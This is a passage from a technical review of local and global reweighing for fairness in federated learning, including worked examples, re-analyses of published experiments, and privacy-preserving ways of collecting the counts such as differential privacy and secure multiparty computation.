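| All men | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| All women | 32% | 38% | 50% |

Local weights close the gap at each client but leave a 24-point gap in the pooled data. Global weights close the pooled gap but put women ahead by about 9 points at client A and 21 points at client B.

### Why local weights leave a pooled gap

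Local weights leave a gap because most of the men are at the client with the higher positive rate. Neither client can correct this using its own counts.

To calculate the remaining gap, let π be a client's share of all records, p_k the share of men at client k and q_k its positive rate. The overall share of men is p and the overall positive rate is q. Local reweighing changes none of these figures, but it gives men and women at client k the same positive rate, q_k. The pooled rates are therefore

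men: Σ π_k p_k q_k / p

women: Σ π_k (1 − p_k) q_k / (1 − p) = (q − Σ π_k p_k q_k) / (1 − p).

Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives

remaining gap = (Σ π_k p_k q_k − p q) / (p (1 − p)).

The numerator is the covariance between the clients' shares of men and their positive rates, with each client weighted by its size. In the example, client A is 30 points above the average share of men and 20 points above the average positive rate, while client B is below both by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 gives 0.24, or 24 points.

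The original gap has a second part, which comes from the gaps inside the clients:

Σ π_k p_k (1 − p_k) × gap_k / (p (1 − p)).

This is (0.5 × 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.125) / 0.25 = 0.12. Local weights therefore remove the 12 points that come from inside the clients and leave the other 24 of the original 36, which come from differences between the clients.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that local reweighing may not achieve fairness over all clients when their group distributions differ. Different group shares alone don't cause this problem, because if every client has the same positive rate, the covariance in the formula is zero and local weights close the pooled gap too. They also close it if every client has the same share of men.

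When the covariance is negative, local weights can even widen the pooled gap. Suppose two other clients have these records:

| | Client C | Client D | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a positive label | 18 of 20 (90%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 46 of 100 |
| Women with a positive label | 52 of 80 (65%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 54 of 100 |

The positive-label rate is 25 points higher for men than for women at each client, but 8 points higher for women overall because most of them are at client C, where positive labels are common. Local weights set the rate for both sexes to 70% at C and 30% at D. The pooled rates become 38% for men and 62% for women, so the overall gap grows from 8 points to 24.

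### Why global weights can reverse a client's gap

Global weights multiply a group's odds of a positive label by the same factor at every client. For men at clients A and B, the factor is 0.74 / 1.56 = 0.47, and for women it is 1.56 / 0.74 = 2.13. Women's odds therefore rise by a factor of about 4.5 relative to men's.

This is the right correction for the pooled data, where men's odds were 4.5 times women's. At client A the ratio was 3 (3:1 against 1:1), and at client B it was about 1.8. The correction is too large for both clients, so women's odds end up higher than men's at each.

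For any client, the gap would close exactly if men's odds were 4.5 times women's, and part of it would remain if the ratio were higher.

The weights may no longer balance the training data when the set of clients changes. If client B left after the server computed the weights, training would continue only on client A's records, in which women lead by 9 points under those weights. Recomputing the weights from A's counts alone would remove that lead.

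### Clients with only one group

If all of a client's records are about men, the number of men equals the number of records. Each local weight is then

N_k × N_k(y) / (N_k × N_k(y)) = 1.

Local reweighing changes nothing at such a client. If every client has only one group, it changes nothing at all.

Suppose one client has the 100 men from the first example and another has the 100 women. The pooled gap is still 36 points, but all of it now comes from differences between the clients, so local weights do not reduce it. The totals have not changed, so the global weights are the same as before and give both sexes a base rate of 50%.

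A client whose data comes almost entirely from one group is in a similar position. The table assumes that the two clients are equal in size and that the share of men at one equals the share of women at the other. Men lead by 25 points at each client that has both sexes.

| Share of men at the two clients | Part of the pooled gap that local weights remove |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25 points |
| 80% and 20% | 16 points |
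| 99% and 1% | 1 point |
| 100% and 0% | 0 points |

Very small groups also lead to empty cells. If a client has only one woman, one of the two cells for women must be empty, so local weights usually cannot close that client's gap. Global weights are still defined for this client if other clients have examples in that cell.

### Fairness at each client and over all clients

The distinction between local and global gaps applies to a model's predictions as well as to the training labels. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) defines global fairness by the gap on all clients' data together and local fairness by the gap on one client's data, so a model can meet one standard and fail the other.

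The two bank branches described at the start were fair locally but not globally, because the gap appeared only in their combined records. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that the global gap can be close to 100 points even when no client has a gap.

The reverse is also possible. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) describes a loan model that approves only men at one client and only women at the other. If both clients have equal numbers of men and women, the two groups have equal approval rates overall, although the gap at each client is 100 percentage points.

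Averaging the clients' gaps does not give the global gap. In the example with clients A and B, the gaps of 25 and 12.5 points average 18.75, but the pooled gap is 36. The pooled gap is the difference between the two groups' overall rates, and each overall rate is an average of the clients' rates, weighted by each client's share of that group. This gives 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40% = 68% for men and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 27.5% = 32% for women.

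*FairFed* uses this calculation to get the global gap without collecting any records. Each client computes its own contribution, and the server adds them up. The formula for the statistical parity difference in the paper's appendix has a misprint. Its second term uses the client's share of positive labels instead of the client's share of the favoured group.

Wang and colleagues prove a general limit on how far local and global fairness can differ. If no client has a gap larger than α, the global gap is at most α + β, where β is the largest relative difference between a client's ratio of women to men and the overall ratio. This limit is useful when clients are similar. With shares of 52% and 48%, β is about 0.08, or 8 points. But client B has four women for every man, compared with one overall, so β is 3, or 300 points. That is larger than any possible gap, so the limit rules nothing out.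 The covariance formula is more informative because it also uses the positive rates.

### Dividing the loss by the wrong total

A common way of averaging a weighted loss can quietly change the global weights. The intended objective is

total loss = (1 / N) × Σ w × loss,

where the sum covers all records at all clients. FedAvg weights each client by its share of the records, N_k / N. Each client should therefore divide its weighted loss by N_k, its number of records, so that N_k cancels.

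Many programs instead divide by the sum of the weights, V_k, to get a weighted average. If the server still averages by the number of records, N_k, this in effect multiplies every weight at client k by N_k / V_k. This does no harm with local weights, because V_k equals N_k unless a cell is empty. With global weights, the two totals usually differ.

For clients A and B, the error is negligible. Their global weights add up to 98.3 and 101.7, so the factors are 1.02 and 0.98, and the pooled gap stays below 0.1 points. It is much larger for the following two clients, which have the same pooled counts and therefore the same global weights:

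| | Client E | Client F |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a positive label | 45 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Women with a positive label | 5 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Sum of global weights | 81.8 | 118.2 |
| Factor from the wrong division | 1.22 | 0.85 |

Client E has a very large gap. Most of its records are in the two cells with a weight of 0.74, so its weights add up to a small total. Dividing by this total restores much of the influence that reweighing removed from client E. The pooled base rates become 54.8% for men and 45.2% for women, a gap of 9.5 points instead of zero.

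There are two ways to fix this:

- Each client divides its weighted loss by its number of records, and the server averages by the number of records.
- Each client divides by its sum of weights, and the server averages by the sums of weights.

Both restore the intended objective. Dividing by the number of records is simpler and does not require giving the server each client's sum of weights, which reveals something about that client's counts.

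The same problem can occur within a client, because neural networks usually train on small batches. If a batch contains many records with large weights, the sum of its weights is also large, so dividing by that sum reduces the influence of those records. In a batch of one record, the weight cancels. This also affects local weights and centralised training.

The standard classification loss in the software library PyTorch, *CrossEntropyLoss*, is a likely source of this error. If the user supplies weights and the labels are class numbers, it divides by the sum of the weights in the batch by default. It also accepts only one weight per class, whereas reweighing needs one per cell. To avoid both problems, the user can set `reduction='none'`, which returns a separate loss for each record, then multiply each loss by the record's weight and divide the sum by the number of records in the batch.

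*Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (El Bacha, Akram and colleagues) uses balanced weights but replaces N with a new constant, which is meant to stop the larger group from dominating. Its printed algorithm also divides the loss on each batch by the sum of the batch's weights. The constant is a factor in every weight, so this division cancels it, and the constant cannot affect the trained model if the algorithm is run as printed.

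### Choosing between local and global weights

Global weights suit a shared model that will be judged by its results for everyone, which Ezzeldin and colleagues consider the goal of fair federated learning. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, argue that fairness on each client's own data matters more to the people affected, because they deal with one client, not the whole network. An applicant whose sex is at a disadvantage at client B gains little if client A favours that sex.

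Whether local weights are a good choice for fairness at each site depends on whether the model can distinguish the sites. The next table shows the gap in average estimates between men and women at clients A and B, assuming that training has reached the best fit to the weighted data. A positive number means that men have the higher estimates.

| | Gap at A | Gap at B | Gap overall |
|---|---|---|---|
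| **Model sees only sex** | | | |
| No weights | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Local weights | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Global weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Model sees sex and client** | | | |
| No weights | 25 | 12.5 | 36 |
| Local weights | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Global weights | −9 | −21 | 2 |

A model whose only input is sex gives all men the same estimate, wherever they apply. With local weights it learns the pooled rates of 62% and 38%, so its estimates for men and women differ by 24 points at both clients, even though neither client's weighted data has a gap. Global weights are better here, even for fairness at each client.

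A model that also takes the client as an input can learn separate rates for each client. Local weights then close the gap at both clients, while global weights give women the higher rate at both. The small overall gap of 2 points arises because global weights slightly change how men and women are distributed between the clients, while real applicants keep the original distribution.

Real models usually fall between these cases. Features such as postcode or hospital type may partly reveal the client even if the data has no column for it. Each site can also adapt the shared model to its own data after training, which has a similar effect to adding the client as a feature. Hamman and Dutta show that their results on local and global fairness also apply to such adapted models.

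The choice between local and global weights also depends on why the clients differ. Suppose client B is a bank branch that rejects more people because it handles riskier types of loan. Global weights would correct for the resulting gap as if it were bias, favouring women over men who apply for the same kind of loan at the same branch. If B instead rejects more people because the bank distrusts the neighbourhood, local weights would leave that bias in place, since it affects men and women at the branch alike. As with base rates in a single dataset, the counts cannot show which explanation is right.

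If the differences between clients are themselves unjustified, one can close the local and global gaps together. Each client uses its own group sizes and cell counts, but the positive rate of all clients:

weight at client k = N_k(s) × P(y) / N_k(s,y),

where P(y) is the label's overall share. In the example, this gives men and women at both clients a base rate of 50%. The cost is that client A's positive rate falls from 70% to 50% and client B's rises from 30% to 50%. If part of that difference is real, the model will be less accurate and its estimates will be wrong for both sites.

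Global weights require all clients to define the groups and the positive label in the same way. Clients must also agree on which attribute to correct. Chang and Shokri consider such agreement unlikely in some networks, because one client may have a large gap by sex and another by race. However, small clients often have too few records for stable local weights.

Whichever weights the clients choose, the evaluation should cover both global and local bias. *LoGoFair* (2025), a method that adjusts predictions after training, is a good example because its experiments report accuracy, the global gap and the largest gap at any client. The largest gap needs a margin of error, since it may come from a client with very few records in one group.

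## Experiments with local and global weights

Abay and colleagues found that local weights worked even when the clients differed greatly, but Ezzeldin and colleagues found that they did worse than global weights in that situation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, and later experiments suggest that how researchers divide the data among clients affects which weights do better.

### Tests of local weights by Abay and colleagues

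Abay and colleagues trained logistic regression models on Adult and COMPAS and measured bias by sex and by race. They kept four features on Adult (sex, race, age and education) and five on COMPAS (sex, race, age, prior offences and charge degree). They set aside a fifth of each dataset as a shared test set and averaged three runs per setting.

In the first tests, the clients had similar data. The tests on Adult used eight clients with 4,884 records each, and those on COMPAS used five with 1,154 each. Local weights brought all four measures of bias into the accepted range on Adult and most of them on COMPAS, while accuracy stayed about the same. The accepted range, taken from AIF360, is −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference measures and 0.8 to 1.2 for the disparate impact ratio.

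The next tests used two clients with 3,735 Adult records each. When bias by sex was the target, one client had 85% men and the other 85% women. Further tests raised these shares to 99% and 100%. Most measures stayed in the accepted range at 85–15 and 99–1. At 100–0, local weights had little or no effect, as expected for clients with only one group.

Three runs are too few to support firm conclusions. Abay and colleagues' measures, apart from the erratic disparate impact ratio, had standard deviations of about 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for an average of three runs therefore extends about 0.5 in each direction, while the gap between men and women in Adult's labels is only 0.19. In some of their runs with global weights, however, the standard deviation was just 0.01.

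The small number of features also matters. Everyone with the same sex, race, age band and education gets the same prediction, so a slight change in the model can change the prediction for that whole group at once. With so few other features, sex and race also have more influence on the predictions, and reweighing is best at removing that influence. Ezzeldin and colleagues used twelve features on Adult. With similar clients, global weights reduced their statistical parity difference from −0.177 to −0.108, just outside the accepted range.

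### When only some clients reweigh

Abay and colleagues also tested having only some clients use local weights. They report a large reduction in bias even when only two of the eight clients used them on the Adult dataset, or one of the five on COMPAS.

This is more than one would expect from the training data. If the clients are similar and a quarter of them reweigh, the gap in the pooled weighted data falls by only a quarter, from 19.5 to 14.6 percentage points on Adult. Predictions can change more if many people are close to the decision threshold, but three runs are too few to establish this.

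Ezzeldin and colleagues later got less encouraging results when they varied the share of clients with local weights from 20% to 100% and combined these weights with their own method of averaging the models. Bias was much larger when few clients reweighed their data, and it fell as more did. At least 40% of the clients had to reweigh before the combination did better than ordinary averaging with local weights at every client. A network that needs to reduce bias substantially should therefore not rely on only a few clients to reweigh.

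### How much of the gap local weights should leave

The covariance formula from the previous section predicts what local weights can achieve in such tests. Suppose the clients differ only in their group shares, so that men have the same base rate at every client and so do women. A client's positive rate then rises in proportion to its share of men, and the covariance equals the pooled gap times the variance of these shares. The part of the gap that local weights leave is therefore

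variance of the clients' shares of men / (p (1 − p)),

where p is the overall share of men. Applied to the tests above, this gives:

| Clients | Part of the pooled gap that remains |
|---|---|
| Similar clients | About 0% |
| Two clients, 85–15 | 49% |
| Two clients, 99–1 | 96% |
| Two clients, 100–0 | 100% |
| Five clients with group shares from 50% to 90% | 10–12% |

The last row refers to a test in which Abay and colleagues varied both the group shares and the client sizes, which ranged from 500 to 2,000 records. They concluded that neither made local weights less effective. But this was an easy test, because the formula predicts that local weights will remove about nine tenths of the gap there.

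Only the result at 99–1 does not fit the formula, which predicts that local weights would remove almost nothing there. This may be because the formula assumes that training finds the best fit to the pooled weighted data. FedAvg is guaranteed to optimise for this only if each client takes a single step per round, using all its records. If clients train for longer, the server averages models that have each adapted to one client's data.

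The effect can be large. For example, clients A and B from the previous section could train a logistic regression whose only input is sex. With local weights, A's own best estimate is 70% for both sexes and B's is 30%. The corresponding log-odds, +0.85 and −0.85, average to zero, so the combined model estimates 50% for everyone. The next table compares the gap in estimates between men and women, in percentage points, at the two extremes.

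| | One step per round | Each client trains to its own best fit |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 36 | 20 |
| Local weights | 24 | 0 |
| Global weights | 0 | −17 |

The amount of local training can therefore determine which weights work better for the shared model. Long local training would explain why local weights still helped at 99–1 but failed at 100–0, since a client with only men cannot learn that sex should make no difference.

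Even so, the 99–1 result depends on very few people. The mostly male client had about 37 women. Its weights for women depend on how many of them had high incomes, which would be about four if the sample was random within each sex.

### The comparison in the FairFed paper

Ezzeldin and colleagues compared FedAvg without weights, with local weights and with global weights. The comparison appears in the first figure of the paper that introduces FairFed, their method for adjusting how the server averages the models. They trained logistic regressions for five clients, averaged the results over 20 random seeds, and computed the global weights from exact counts without privacy noise.

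The parameter α controls how much the clients differ. For each group, the experimenters draw five shares that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and divide that group's records among the clients in those proportions. With α = 5,000, each client gets almost exactly a fifth of each group. With α = 0.1, one client usually gets most of a group. In an example in the appendix, one client has 96% of the favoured group and another has 83% of the disadvantaged one. With α = 10, the clients' shares in the example range from 12% to 30%.

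The published figure has no scale for heterogeneity, but the preprint gives the values of α, and its tables contain the exact results. These are the equal opportunity differences on Adult:

| α | No weights | Local weights | Global weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.174 | −0.065 | −0.030 |
| 0.2 | −0.173 | −0.042 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | −0.176 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 10 | −0.179 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | −0.180 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

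Accuracy was between 82.9% and 83.7% throughout. Global weights were clearly better only in the two most uneven settings, where local weights still removed more than half of the gap.

Neither local nor global weights made much difference on COMPAS, where race was the sensitive attribute. At α = 0.1, the equal opportunity difference was −0.065 without weights, −0.062 with local weights and −0.060 with global weights. The weights also had little effect when clients had similar data, so heterogeneity does not explain the small effect. In the centralised tests by Hastings Blow and colleagues, reweighing COMPAS by race also had very little effect on logistic regression.

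Several details call for caution:

- The main results table has a row for the best of three local methods, which is not always reweighing. The figures for local weights alone are in the preprint's appendix.
- For each method, the paper reports the learning rate that gave the smallest equal opportunity difference, out of three tried. It gives no margins of error, so differences of 0.01 mean little.
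- The averages keep their signs. If women were ahead in some runs and men in others, the average could be close to zero although most runs had a gap.
- The text credits global weights with a 73% improvement on Adult at α = 0.1, but the table implies 83%.
- The caption of the appendix example says the split is by sex, but only 14% of the Adult records are in the disadvantaged group. That matches the share of non-white people, whereas a third of the people in Adult are women.

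If the clients in the appendix example differ only in group shares, the formula predicts that local weights leave 86% of the gap in base rates at α = 0.1 and 3% at α = 10. The trained model at α = 0.1 kept 37% of its equal opportunity difference. The 86% and 37% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different measures and different draws of clients. The predicted pattern still holds, and local weights again removed more bias than a best fit to the pooled data would suggest.

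### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies reached different conclusions in large part because they defined success differently. Abay and colleagues checked whether each measure fell within the accepted range, while Ezzeldin and colleagues checked how close it came to zero. The type of split cannot explain the difference, because both studies varied only the clients' group shares. The worst result for local weights in the table above, −0.065, would have counted as a success in the earlier study. So would every equal opportunity difference on COMPAS in the FairFed paper, including those obtained without weights.

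Abay and colleagues tested global weights only on similar clients, where local and global weights should give almost the same result. Their experiments therefore show that local weights can help heterogeneous clients, but not whether global weights would help them more.

Global weights also work best when clients differ only in their proportions of men and women. Men's odds of a positive label are then the same multiple of women's odds at every client, so one set of global weights closes the gap at all of them, however long they train. This does not apply to clients A and B, whose base rates within each sex also differ.

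### Splits by both group and label

Two later studies made both group shares and base rates uneven across clients by distributing each combination of group and label separately. Salazar, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *FAIR-FATE*, tested local and global weights as baselines for a new method. They trained small neural networks with between 10 and 20 clients. They measured fairness as the lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the higher, so 1 is ideal. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs in the most uneven setting.

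| Dataset and attribute | No weights | Local weights | Global weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.59 ± 0.34 | 0.93 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.28 |
| Adult, sex | 0.41 ± 0.30 | 0.69 ± 0.19 | 0.66 ± 0.27 |
| Law School, race | 0.87 ± 0.13 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.10 |

Global weights no longer had an advantage. Across the two uneven settings and four datasets, local weights gave the better ratio of positive predictions five times and global weights twice, with one tie. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The results for true positive rates were also mixed. On Law School, the ratio was 0.67 with local weights and 0.86 with global weights, but the standard deviations were 0.46 and 0.30. When Salazar and colleagues instead divided the records at random, the two methods' ratios of positive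 predictions matched to two decimal places on all four datasets.

Global weights were also less stable, as their ratio of positive predictions varied more between runs in seven of the eight uneven cases. Two features of the set-up may have contributed. Each client made ten passes through its data per round, which favours local weights in the example with clients A and B. Only about a third of the clients took part in each round, so the global weights, which balance the data of all clients together, did not necessarily balance the data in use.

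An extra test in the FairFed preprint gave a similar result. Ezzeldin and colleagues created two clients with only women and three with only men, and divided the labels unevenly within each sex. Local weights had no effect, as expected. Global weights reduced the equal opportunity difference by only 15%, although they remove the gap in base rates between women and men in the pooled data.

Wang and colleagues tested local weights, but not global ones, with 10 clients and 20 repetitions. They used logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS and a neural network that detects smiles in the CelebA photographs of celebrities. Each client made one pass through its data per round. The table gives absolute gaps in percentage points, without weights and then with local weights.

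| Dataset and attribute | Clients | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | Uneven (α = 0.5) | 2.9 → 2.0 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| Adult, race | Similar (α = 100) | 4.7 → 2.9 | 3.3 → 6.5 |
| COMPAS, sex | Uneven | 4.5 → 3.4 | 3.9 → 2.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | Similar | 8.2 → 5.8 | 7.8 → 5.0 |
| CelebA, sex | Uneven | 14.7 → 13.7 | 7.5 → 1.3 |
| CelebA, sex | Similar | 13.6 → 13.8 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

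On Adult and COMPAS, local weights reduced the gap in positive predictions between groups by a quarter to two fifths, and by only slightly less when clients were uneven. But on Adult with similar clients, they roughly doubled the gap in true positive rates. This side effect comes from reweighing itself rather than from differences between clients.

The photographs gave the opposite result: true positive rates were almost equal for men and women, but positive predictions barely changed. The network recognised smiles correctly about 92% of the time, so it reproduces any real difference in how often the men and women in the photographs smile. Reweighing only stops it from using sex as an extra clue.

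Without weights, the gaps in positive predictions on Adult and COMPAS were smaller with uneven clients, but heterogeneity did not necessarily make the models fairer. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 65.9% with similar clients to 57.4% with uneven ones. A model that has learned little may have a small gap because its predictions depend less on anything, including sex. Gaps at different levels of heterogeneity can therefore be compared only alongside accuracy.

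### Clients from real data

Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested local weights on two datasets with natural divisions. The first contains 1.66 million US census records from 2018. The 50 states and Puerto Rico were the clients, the task was to predict an income above $50,000, and race was the sensitive attribute. Local weights changed the equal opportunity difference from −0.062 to −0.066 and the statistical parity difference from −0.102 to −0.106. The weights clearly did not help, but these changes are too small to count as harm.

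The paper attributes this result to heterogeneity between the states, but differences in racial shares alone cannot fully explain it. The white share ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. If the states differed only in these shares, local weights would leave at most 55% of the gap in base rates. Either the base rates within each racial group also differ between states, or the predictions reproduce most of the gap through features such as education and type of employment. A test with global weights would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none for this dataset.

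The second dataset comes from wearable sensors on nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital. The task is to predict whether someone's stress on a given day is above their own average. The clients are three occupational groups:

| Client | Records | Women | Days with high stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses, day shift | 707 | 82% | 55% |
| Registered nurses, night shift | 609 | 77% | 43% |
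| Nursing assistants | 244 | 61% | 35% |

The covariance formula, applied to these figures, predicts that local weights will leave a gap of only 2.7 percentage points in the pooled labels, because the clients' shares of women are fairly similar. Local weights worked well here, reducing the statistical parity difference from −0.166 to −0.041 and the equal opportunity difference from −0.199 to −0.064. However, the model was poor. Its accuracy was 56.7%, while always predicting low stress would be right for about 53% of the records.

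Newer studies add little direct evidence about plain reweighing. *FedFACT* (2025) uses FairFed as a baseline, but does not test local or global weights on their own. Its experiments use only two clients for COMPAS and five for the other datasets, so that each client has enough records to measure local fairness. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) uses census data divided among the same 51 clients, with sex as the sensitive attribute in three tasks and race in one, and averages results over five runs. Such a design would test global weights better than another artificial division of Adult.

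*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that a model with good average performance may still harm particular clients. The evidence on reweighing has a serious gap here, because the results above describe bias only over all clients together. They do not show how often global weights put the other group at a disadvantage at individual clients, as happened at clients A and B.

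## Collecting the counts without exposing clients

Computing the global weights requires adding up each cell's count across all clients. Ezzeldin and colleagues computed the weights from exact counts, but real clients may be unwilling or legally unable to reveal theirs. Researchers have tried having each client add noise to its counts, splitting the counts among several servers, and encrypting them so that the server sees only the sum.

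### What the counts reveal

If each client is one person's phone, all its records belong to one group. Suppose an app predicts which films people will like, and one user's phone reports 34 liked and 16 disliked films in the cells for women and zeros in the cells for men. The zeros show that the user is a woman, and the other counts show how many films she rated and how many she liked. If the label were a diagnosis, the counts would reveal information about her health.

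Counts from a hospital or bank with thousands of records reveal less about individuals, but can still expose them. If a hospital has only one patient from a minority, its counts show whether that patient has the illness. If it reports its counts again after adding one patient, the difference between the two reports reveals that patient's group and label. A bank's counts also show its approval rates for men and women, which it may want to keep from competitors.

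Hiding each client's counts from the server does not solve the whole problem, because clients can work back from the global weights. In the example with clients A and B, the weights for women are 1.5625 for a positive label and 0.735 for a negative one. Each weight is the label's overall share divided by its share among women. If q is the overall positive rate, then

q / 1.5625 + (1 − q) / 0.735 = 1,

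which gives q = 0.5. The positive rate among women is therefore 0.5 / 1.5625 = 32%. The same calculation with the weights of men and women for one label shows that half the records are about women. If client A knows that there are 200 records, it can infer that 32 of the 100 women have a positive label. It then subtracts its own 10 and finds that client B has 22. With more clients, all but one would have to pool their counts to do this.

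Cryptography can protect each client's counts on the way to the server, but protecting the published weights requires adding noise. The usual standard is differential privacy, under which removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is 1.5 for an ε of 0.4, 2.7 for 1, 148 for 5 and about 22,000 for 10.

Adding a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε (standard deviation √2/ε) protects a count. Each record is in only one cell, so adding a separate random number to each cell protects all four counts at the same ε. Moving a record from one cell to another changes two counts, so the noise must be twice as large if the guarantee is to cover that too. Privacy loss adds up across collections, so ten collections with an ε of 0.4 have a total ε of 4.

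### Noise added by each client

In the global method of Abay and colleagues, clients add noise to their own counts, so they do not have to trust the server with exact figures. The method needs no encryption.

However, the noise accumulates across clients. If K clients each add independent noise, the standard deviation of the total noise is √(2K) / ε, which is √K times as large as if noise were added only once. Spreading the same records over more clients therefore increases the noise without increasing the total counts.

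For example, the company that accepted 450 of 900 men and 30 of 100 women might have its records spread over ten branches. With an ε of 0.4, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 3.5 if it is added once, but 11 if every branch adds its own. The table shows the effect of an error of that size in the count of accepted women alone.

| Noise | Count of accepted women | Their weight | Gap in the weighted data |
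|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.60 | None |
| One dose | 26.5 | 1.74 | Women 3 points ahead |
| One dose | 33.5 | 1.49 | Men 3 points ahead |
| Ten doses | 19 | 2.22 | Women 11 points ahead |
| Ten doses | 41 | 1.31 | Men 8 points ahead |

The original gap was 20 points, so noise from ten branches can create a gap about half that size in either direction. Because the count is in the weight's denominator, a count that is 11 too low changes the weight about twice as much as one that is 11 too high. With 100 branches, the standard deviation of the noise would be 35, which is more than the count itself, so the noisy count could be zero or negative and give no usable weight.

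The server can round the noisy counts, set a minimum count or merge cells without further loss of privacy, because it uses only numbers that are already protected. But these steps cannot recover the information lost to the noise.

Encryption does not stop noise from accumulating if every client still adds as much as the sum alone would need. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) encrypt counts of predictions by group so that only the sum can be read, but each client first adds its own Laplace noise. With 100 clients, an ε of 0.5 and counts that one record changes by at most 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of 28, compared with 2.8 if noise were added only once.

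### Is an epsilon of 0.4 enough?

Abay and colleagues tested client-side noise on the Adult dataset with eight clients and sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs. The last column shows how many of the four means are in the accepted range (within 0.1 of zero for the differences and within 0.2 of 1 for the ratio).

| ε | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference | Disparate impact ratio | In range |
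|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.01 | 3 |
| 1.0 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 1.11 | 3 |
| 0.8 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.26 | 0.09 ± 0.16 | 1.84 ± 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 2.02 ± 1.62 | 1 |

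They conclude that the method is effective with an ε as low as 0.4, partly because the F1 score, which measures how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms, fell sharply at lower values of ε. The bias measures do not support this threshold. At 0.4, two of the four means are outside the accepted range, while at 0.2, with twice as much noise, all four are inside it. The 95% confidence interval for the equal opportunity difference at 0.4 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no bias to a very large bias.

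One entry must also be wrong. At an ε of 1.0, the statistical parity differences imply that women had the lower selection rate in all three runs, so the ratio was below 1 each time. Three ratios between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation of 1.11.

The noise in the counts is probably too small to explain why the results at 0.4 varied so much. The smallest cell, women with high incomes, has about 1,400 training records across all eight clients. The total noise has a standard deviation of 10, which changes the cell's weight of about 2.2 by less than 1%. A more likely cause is the small number of features, which, as explained earlier, makes the predictions sensitive to slight changes in the model. At 0.01, however, the noise has a standard deviation of 400, more than a quarter of the cell's count, so the weights become unreliable.

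For eight clients of this size, an ε of 0.4 is therefore reasonable, but because of the cell sizes rather than the results in the table. The relative error of a cell's total is roughly

√(2K) / (ε × count).

If each client adds its own noise at an ε of 0.4, the smallest cell needs at least 200 records with eight clients, but 2,000 with 800 clients, to keep the typical error in its count below 5%. This approach therefore suits a few large organisations much better than many phones.

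### Noise added once by several servers

PrivFairFL, by Pentyala and colleagues, is designed for clients that are individual people. It uses secure multiparty computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without seeing the inputs. The steps are:

1. Each client counts its positive and negative examples and records its group as 0 or 1.
2. The client splits each number into random shares and sends them to different servers.
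3. The servers add up the counts for each group without seeing them.
4. They jointly generate one Laplace number per cell, also in shares, and add it to the total.
5. They compute the weights from the noisy totals and publish only the weights.

To split the count 34, for example, a client could draw 62 and 81 at random and choose 91 as the third share. The shares add up to 234, whose last two digits are the count. In one of the versions tested, each of three servers receives two of the three shares. A single server's shares reveal nothing about the count, but any two servers together have all three shares and can recover it.

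The servers add a count to the right group's total by multiplying it by the client's 0 or 1. Both numbers stay in shares during the multiplication, so the servers do not learn the person's group. No server knows the noise either, so none can subtract it.

By default, PrivFairFL computes balanced weights. It can also compute Kamiran–Calders weights, since these require only the same counts and a different final formula.

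The main assumption is that not too many servers collude. Versions with two or three servers tolerate at most one dishonest server, and the two-server versions are slower. The choice of version also depends on whether a dishonest server follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should, or breaks the protocol. No version can verify that a client has reported its true counts.

Computing the weights for 109 clients took 0.02 seconds with three servers that follow the rules. The slowest version, with two servers and protection against active cheating, took 3.55 seconds. The servers were in the same data centre, so the calculation would take longer on servers run by separate organisations. Finding organisations that are willing to run the servers and unlikely to collude may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

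### Results of PrivFairFL

Pentyala and colleagues ran tests on two datasets in which each client is one person. In ADS, 109 people each rated 300 advertisements, and in a sample from MovieLens, 75 people rated films. The task is to predict whether a person will rate an item above 3 out of 5. All results are averages of three runs, and the gaps are absolute values.

The private methods in the table train with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on an update and adds noise. This training has its own privacy loss, in addition to the ε of 1 for the weights.

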